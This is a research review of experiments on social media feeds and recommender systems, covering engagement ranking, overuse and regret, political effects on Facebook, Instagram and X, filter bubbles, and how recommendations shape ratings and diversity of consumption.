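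Rating a tweet for a survey takes a few seconds, which leaves little time for reflection. People may also say they don't want to see an angry tweet because they would be embarrassed to say otherwise. The volunteers were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Ranking also partly shaped the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

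### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the same twenty or so tweets, taking the ten the user had rated highest and breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common.

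Under engagement ranking, 16 per cent of the political tweets people saw came from the other side, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed. So a feed that gave people what they asked for might be calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Users could give only three answers, so many tweets tied, and breaking those ties against hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with the user's own side. The researchers also had very few tweets to work with, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them.

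Later experiments give consistent evidence that engagement ranking can be improved, but mixed evidence on whether following people's stated preferences narrows what they see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds. These resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did, yet they contained about as much news from across the political divide. Participants said they wanted a range of political views. The difference in methods may explain the conflict with the Twitter result, since someone choosing a whole feed can include some disagreement even if she would reject most opposing posts when rating them one at a time.

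How a company asks people what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on interviews about what each person wanted with a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview version 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent, and had no preference in the remaining cases. Another group filled in structured settings instead, and preferred the resulting feeds 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent. A company that offered only a settings page might therefore wrongly conclude that its feed already gave users what they wanted.

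Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of toxic posts and of people who post constantly. The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. After the election, users of the less toxic feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

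People did not seem to miss the outrage when using the less toxic feed. Brady's team did not ask them to design that feed, however, so the experiment does not test whether they would have asked for the outrage to be removed. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people who have already quit a larger network may be unusually keen on a calm one.

### Why a system that learns from users can work against their values

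Replies may explain part of the gap between what people say they want and what their feeds show them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds.

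Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect mismatch). But the posts that X's algorithm moved up the feed conflicted slightly with users' values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was just above zero.

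People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies conflicted slightly with their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and the system then shows them more of those posts, as might happen to the nurse who corrects false claims about vaccines.

This explanation is plausible, particularly since X gives replies far more weight than likes, but the evidence is thin because the researchers recorded just 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies are rare. People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. For example, a man who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime in his town.

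### How long people mean to stay

A user can approve of every clip and still have meant to stop an hour earlier. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this problem in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps. More than half said they used their phones too much, and hardly anyone said too little. The average participant wanted to cut Facebook use by 22 per cent but did not want to change how much they used maps, as one would expect of a tool people open to get somewhere.

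The experiment had two treatments, which the researchers assigned at random and independently of each other:

- **A bonus.** For three weeks, a quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of the six apps.
- **A limit tool.** Sixty per cent could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When the time ran out the app closed. Depending on the version of the tool, users could extend the limit at once, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

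People with the bonus cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is habit-forming, since using them less while being paid made people use them less later.

The limit tool cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, even though nobody was paid to use it. By the end, 78 per cent still had limits strict enough to have restricted their original use. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is better evidence than a survey answer, because someone who only wanted to sound disciplined could have left the limits off. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and Allcott and colleagues expect the tool alone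 would have had a smaller effect. People spent about half the time saved on other apps on the same phone.

### Where the figure of 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. A person has a self-control problem, in their sense, if she uses the apps more than she would have chosen for herself in advance.

The first part is the direct effect of temptation. They assume that the limit tool removes temptation completely, so this effect equals the fall in use over the first three weeks with the tool, 24.3 minutes a day.

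The second part is habit. From the way the bonus effect faded, they estimate that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. If temptation adds *D* minutes a day in the long run, then *D* must include both the direct effect and the habit that *D* itself keeps up:

$$D = 24.3 + 0.49D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{24.3}{0.51} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

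That is 31 per cent of 153 minutes.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from measured behaviour and half from the model of habit. Under that model, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, which possibly arose because people lost some of their motivation to use the limits. The measured reduction of 16 per cent is therefore the safer figure for what people achieved with the tool. It may understate the problem, because people often extended their limits, so the tool probably did not remove all temptation. "Social media use" also describes the total only loosely, since 44 of the 153 minutes were spent in web browsers.

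People vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A feed could therefore serve one user well while keeping another up every night.

Overuse also doesn't mean people would be better off without the apps. The summary puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cites estimates that individual platforms give their users $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value. The participants who earned the bonus reported slightly better well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, but no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

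The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common in feeds, and it included no one under 18. People also forecast their own use fairly well. Those without either treatment underestimated it by about 4 per cent, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent totals. The two-selves model assumes that people foresee their own behaviour about this well.

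### What people regret

*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) asked people about individual sessions soon after they happened. Regret was highest on average after sessions on TikTok and YouTube. It correlated only weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with how far people felt they had overrun the time they intended (0.48). Someone may not regret an hour of videos she had planned to watch, but may regret ten minutes if she had opened the app to check one message.

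This fits the limit experiment, in which people also wanted to stay closer to their own plans. It also supports Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that platforms ask people how long they meant to stay. But the link between regret and staying longer than intended may be weaker than it looks, because a person who feels bad about a session may both report regret and decide afterwards that she never meant to stay so long. Asking people for their intended time before they open the app would avoid this.

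People regretted sessions they found more meaningful only slightly less (a correlation of −0.18), so someone can learn something worthwhile from a video and still regret the time spent watching it.

### Why people pay to stay and would pay to shut the app down

A person might use an app every day, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with US college students and real money. They first asked for the lowest payment each student would accept to give up TikTok for four weeks while other people kept it. In their method, a student names her price and a separate procedure draws an offer. If the offer is at least her price, she receives it and gives up the app. Naming a false price can only hurt her, since it might make her refuse a deal she wanted or accept one she didn't.

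Student users valued four weeks of TikTok at an average of $55, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The value fell to $39 if fewer people on campus were using it. But users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. The average rose to $43 when students who did not use TikTok were included.

Both answers can be sincere because they compare different situations. Suppose a typical user values a month in which nobody on campus has TikTok at $0. She would pay $24 to have that month instead of one in which everyone has TikTok, so she values the month with everyone on it at −$24. If she alone left, she would need $55 to feel as well off as when everyone had it, so she values being the only one without TikTok at −$79.

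| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone has it except her | −$79 |

These prices fit the earlier example of the class whose students all stay because leaving alone would be worse. Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using an app they wished did not exist.

The effect was weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. The 2023 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reported that users would need to be paid $47 to leave Instagram on their own but would pay $10 for everyone to leave. It estimated that 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the app existed, so about half of Instagram's users were better off or unaffected.

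The amount people demand to give up an app can overstate how much they value it. Someone who opens TikTok twenty times a day may ask for a lot of money because the first week without it would be unpleasant, even if she would hardly miss it by the fourth. People also tend to ask more for giving up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Either tendency could inflate the $55, but neither explains why users would pay to shut TikTok down, since both should make them more reluctant to lose it. The $24 has a different weakness, because paying to be rid of an app can be a way of showing disapproval. A campus shutdown would also leave friends at other colleges online, so it only approximates a world without TikTok.

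The students priced the whole app, not the order of its clips, so the study doesn't show that the ranking is bad. Donaldson (2026) points out in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that the trap doesn't require addiction.

Still, the two problems could reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues note in their 2026 summary that when one person's use draws in others, her overuse leads them to overuse too. If a student stays up posting until one in the morning, her friends miss more by going to bed at eleven.

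## Do feeds change political opinions?

Simulated recommenders can learn to shift the opinions of simulated users, but the people who built the simulations decided how easily those users' opinions would change. Researchers have also altered real volunteers' feeds and then asked them about politics. Switching off the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram made no detectable difference to volunteers' political attitudes, while switching volunteers on X to an algorithmic feed moved them slightly to the right.

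### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over the writing, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

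In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of volunteers from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. All participants had responded to an invitation at the top of their feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarised, but also less knowledgeable about the campaign and less politically active.

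On Facebook, the switch to a chronological feed increased political content by 15 per cent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 per cent, and reduced uncivil posts by 43 per cent. People also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The switch cut their time on the platform by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time there than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more.

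The researchers found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, on how far apart they were on the issues, or on affective polarisation, which is dislike of supporters of the opposing party. Cunningham (2023), who helped compile the results of three of the Meta experiments, puts their effects on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year, so even an effect of 0.03 would equal only about one year of that growth.

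Other experiments from the same project had similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, the amount of political news fell by more than half and people knew less about the news, but their polarisation did not significantly change. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for some of about 63,000 users in the six weeks before the election.

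Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, offered several possible explanations. Three months may be too short, the platforms may already have had their effect over many years, or people may get enough political information elsewhere to make up for any change in their feeds.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the feed they used as a comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of the changes using a separate set of Facebook data. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from election day until early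 March.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for nearly half of the gap between the feeds in views of untrustworthy content. For every 100 such views in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the changes cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent, it would have been about 78 without them. The true share is uncertain because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams classified untrustworthy content differently.

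This criticism most weakens the idea that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, since people's views stayed much the same despite large differences between the feeds. But it means that for more than half its length, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked feed. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can now repeat the experiments because the platforms have changed so much. Instagram, for example, moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

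A newer result from the project has drawn similar objections. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 per cent and found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the study good science but points out that it removed only about three of the average Facebook participant's 250 daily posts. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. The experiment is therefore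 good evidence about removing known untrustworthy sources for a few months, but it provides little evidence about misleading content in general.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. They did not need X's help, because in 2023 any user could choose either feed. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after the experiment. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

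The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks that summer. Some people therefore kept their usual feed, some switched the algorithm on, and some switched it off. The table shows what they thought afterwards.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
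| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching on moved people in a conservative direction on all three measures. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people, lined up from most liberal to most conservative, to about 55th place. The effect of switching off was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

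Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or affective polarisation. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

Costa asks in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Gauthier's university, what could happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. Opinions may not shift much further. If every seven weeks added another 0.12, a user would move by almost 0.9 standard deviations in a year, and people who had used the algorithmic feed all along should have been far more conservative than those who had just switched, but the table shows that their answers were about the same. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older and better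 educated, but it fits an effect that arrives fairly quickly and then levels off.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 21) and slightly more conservative posts (17 per cent, compared with 15). Liberal posts were much more common than conservative ones in both feeds, at 32 per cent of the chronological feed and 33 per cent of the algorithmic one.

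People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see those activists' posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone they follow. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off changed the mix of news and activists in people's feeds, but did not significantly change the conservative share or the accounts they followed.

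The man chose to follow the activist, but he might never have come across her in a chronological feed. This complicates Nick Clegg's defence that users' own choices shape their feeds.

It could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political opinions. They only tested switching the algorithm off for people who had already been using ranked feeds. If those feeds had led people to follow accounts that influenced them, they would still have been following those accounts during the experiment. A null result would therefore be expected whether or not the algorithm had earlier changed people's opinions.

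The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed, a difference of roughly ten people in a group of about 280. The experiment also did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so it does not show that following them changed opinions.

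Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether partly test whether the accounts they follow hide the algorithm's effects, since leaving removes both. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it during the 2020 election may have reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold for significance the researchers had set, and polarisation barely changed. If continuing to follow the same accounts were all that hid the effects of Facebook's algorithm, one might have expected a clearer change in 2020.

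The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and both found no effect on affective polarisation. The X study's new finding is the effect of switching the algorithm on, which the Meta study did not test.

### How far the X result can be trusted

The main finding rests on 1,206 people who were using the chronological feed when the study began, an unusual minority who had turned down X's default. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. If such people also react differently to new content, users who kept the default might have responded differently to having the algorithmic feed switched on. Many of the 1,206 had presumably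 used the algorithmic feed before, so the study does not show how it affects someone who has never seen it.

The political outcomes came from surveys, and participants knew which feed they were using. Because they did not know what the researchers expected to find, they were less likely to give answers to please them. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

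Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the methods but warned against applying the result to other countries or platforms. The experiment took place in one summer, about nine months after Elon Musk bought the company and a year before he endorsed Trump. X has since changed how it ranks posts. Whether the owner's political interests affect what the algorithm promotes is a separate question.

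Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the experts, thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. X's algorithm promoted posts that got many reactions, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Like reallyeli's simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds, this one doesn't require software that plans to change anyone. So the X result supports the claim that recommenders can change users, but not Stuart Russell's further claim that they learn to do so because changed users are more predictable.

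### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for instance, contained less incivility but more politics. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one aspect of the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

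Researchers recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model to detect eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Before the researchers intervened, such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

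After three days of normal use, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer than the control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, and people saw 23 per cent more.

The researchers asked people to rate their warmth towards supporters of the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to the national rise in affective polarisation over about three years. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

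Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which only just excludes zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling, but not in the final survey. The sample left out people whose feeds contained almost no politics.

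Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. A larger study might find a small difference, but the result suggests that X could show people fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

Feeds may also change what people believe about one another. Northwestern University reports that in William Brady's Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the opposing party, especially after the election. But they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

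### Political filter bubbles

A filter bubble forms when software shows people mainly views they already hold. On Facebook in 2020, the median user got 50 per cent of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and 15 per cent from sources on the other side. Much of this came from people's own choices of friends, pages and groups, and very little of it was political news. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the like-minded share for some users during the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were, how they felt about the other party or whether they believed false claims.

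X's algorithm seems to have made Democrats' feeds slightly less one-sided. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts in their algorithmic feeds, against 5.4 per cent in their chronological ones. This fits the earlier finding by Smitha Milli and colleagues that engagement ranking showed Twitter users more posts from their political opponents. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent, yet their opinions moved more than Democrats' did. The balance between left and right may therefore matter less than who is posting, since activists took up much of the space that news organisations lost.

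Evidence about YouTube is mixed, and most of it concerns what the site recommends. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev examined recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral videos over radical ones. Another study in the survey found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning users. Gauthier and colleagues cite more recent work that found little evidence of one.

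Studies of this kind cannot show whether viewers change their minds. In experiments that slanted YouTube's recommendations, people's opinions moved only slightly in the short term. This makes it unlikely that one evening of viewing would greatly change someone's opinions, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of watching the same channels for years.

### How large the effects are

The table compares the main experiments. SD stands for standard deviation.

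| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings towards the other party | Views on issues and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | Change below 0.03 SD | No detectable change |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | 70% less from untrustworthy sources | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero |
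| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder | Not measured |

Effects measured in degrees are hard to compare with effects measured in standard deviations. If three years of the national trend equals 2.1 degrees, an effect of that size is roughly 0.08 standard deviations by Cunningham's figure for the trend. This conversion is loose because the two comparisons may rest on different surveys, but it suggests that targeting hostile posts changed people's feelings more than switching off the whole algorithm did.

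These effects are too small to turn a typical Democrat into a Republican. Small shifts can still matter in a close election, especially if they go in the same direction. But none of the experiments in the table showed that a feed changed anyone's vote.

Cunningham also warns that feeds could have large effects on society even if experiments find small ones. An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks, while their friends, their politicians and the journalists they read keep using the ordinary ones. Belén Laspra, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that only about 21 per cent of American adults say they use X, but that journalists and political leaders are very active there and carry its arguments into other media. If ranking rewards politicians for angrier speeches, both the treatment and control groups will hear those speeches on the evening news,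 so comparing the groups will not reveal the effect.

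## Do recommendations change tastes and narrow choice?

In the experiments on political feeds, researchers could ask people for their opinions directly. Tastes in music, films and shopping are harder to measure because researchers usually see only what people played, watched or bought. If a music service adds jazz to a listener's mix and he plays more of it, he may have come to like jazz more, or he may just be playing what the service offers. Recommendations can affect him in four ways, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

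| What changes | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| What the service offers | His mix contains more jazz | Compare what the service showed to randomly chosen groups |
| What he chooses | He plays more jazz | Vary the recommendations at random and count plays |
| How he rates it | He gives a jazz album four stars instead of three | Vary the displayed prediction at random and compare ratings |
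| His lasting taste | Months later, he still picks jazz from a full and neutral menu | Stop the recommendations, give everyone the same menu and see what they choose |

Most research on recommenders measures choices or ratings, which do not by themselves show a lasting change in taste. If a café stops serving tea, its customers will drink more coffee, even if they like tea as much as before.

### How early popularity can decide what people choose

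For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website called Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. They chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

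The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts into eight "worlds". Each world began with no downloads and kept its own count, so the same songs had eight separate chances to succeed with similar audiences.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among independent listeners, who chose without seeing the download counts. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

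The team first ran the experiment with songs in random positions on a grid. In a second run, people who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. Convenience may explain part of this change, since the top of a list is the easiest place to start.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed people false popularity figures that inverted the songs' true popularity. Over time the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

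A recommender trained on clicks could likewise keep an item ahead because it happened to get more clicks early on. But Music Lab did not personalise anything, and each person took part only once. It showed that other people's choices affect which songs someone downloads at the time, but it did not test whether she still likes them a month later.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Many services display a prediction of how much a user will like something. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), tested whether seeing this prediction affects the rating people give afterwards. They showed the same sitcom episode to 206 people who had never seen the programme. Most participants read a made-up prediction, presented as a recommender's, that they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5.

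| When and how viewers saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. Predictions had about the same effect whether people saw them before or after watching. A prediction shown after the episode cannot change how much someone enjoyed watching it, so the predictions probably affected how people turned their experience into a score. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the difference in ratings between the groups shown high and low predictions was no longer statistically significant.

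In a second experiment, 197 people received predictions from a working recommender, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Average ratings were 0.40 above the system's true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. Showing unaltered predictions made no difference compared with showing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers shifted the prediction.

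This makes recommenders look more accurate than they are. In the first experiment, a prediction of 4.5 was 1.28 points away from the average rating of people who saw no prediction, but only 1.02 points away from the average rating of people who saw it before watching. The apparent error shrank by a fifth because their ratings moved towards the prediction. If the company then trains its system on those ratings, the training data will include some of the prediction's error.

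*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found in laboratory work that graphical displays weakened the influence of recommendations on users' ratings, but none eliminated it.

### Why people watch recommended films

A recommendation may work by making someone aware of a film or by persuading them that they would enjoy it. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user and compared those films with others it had not recommended to the same user. They also asked users what they expected of films they had not seen.

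Recommending a film increased viewing more than just displaying it to users did. Recommendations changed how good people expected films to be and led them to look for more information. People were more likely to watch a film if they expected it to be good and felt sure about it. Recommendations increased viewing more by changing these beliefs than by bringing films to people's attention, particularly among less experienced users.

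A recommender can lead a user to start watching Korean thrillers without changing her taste, just as someone may click on a new YouTube channel's videos only because they now know it exists. This is more innocent than the influence Stuart Russell fears. But a belief can change without becoming more accurate, and the experiments with invented star ratings show that people give some weight to a prediction even when it is wrong.

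### How each person can see more while everyone sees less

Recommenders can make each person's choices more varied while making the group's choices less varied. Suppose four friends each read two books a year, all different. A bookshop then recommends the same four bestsellers to all of them, and they read those instead. Each friend now reads four books a year instead of two, but the group as a whole reads only four different titles instead of eight.

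| | Different books per person | Different books across the group |
|---|---|---|
| Each friend chooses alone | 2 | 8 |
| All four follow the same bestseller list | 4 | 4 |
| Each gets two personal suggestions | 2 | 8 |

Now suppose the shop replaces the bestseller list with two personal suggestions for each friend, again all different. Each person's reading becomes narrower, but the group's becomes broader. So a recommender's effect depends on what it replaces as well as how it works.

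*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites two field experiments that found different patterns. It cites Lee and Hosanagar's randomised experiment on retail sales as evidence that recommendations can help individual shoppers explore while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Both effects can occur if recommendations lead most shoppers to the same new products. It cites Holtz and colleagues' podcast experiment on Spotify as evidence that recommendations can reduce the variety in people's listening.

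Barlacchi and colleagues then simulated two years of purchases and plays, starting from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each purchase or play, a simulated user either picked from 20 recommendations or chose independently from a mixture of popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested eight kinds of recommender, varied how often users followed the recommendations, and regularly retrained each recommender on the users' choices.

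They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly everything. At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often were generally spreading their consumption more evenly. The effect was strong for music and mild for shopping.

Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody always did. When users followed its suggestions 80 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, coffee sales rose by 36 per cent and sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

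Barlacchi and colleagues found that individual consumption became less even over the course of each simulation. They conclude that the increase in variety is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. But the decline was similar however often people followed recommendations, so it is hard to attribute to the recommendations. The simulated users also drew many of their independent choices from their own past favourites, so some repetition was built into the simulation.

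The measure may also cause part of the decline, because it is calculated from a user's consumption history. Suppose a woman buys coffee every week, along with one thing she has never bought before. After four weeks she has bought coffee four times and four other items once each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.30. After 48 weeks the coefficient is 0.48. By this measure her shopping has become much less diverse, although her habits have not changed and she has tried 48 new things.

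Variety can also appear to increase without people exploring. With one recommender on Last.fm, the apparent gain came from people dividing their listening more evenly among artists they already played.

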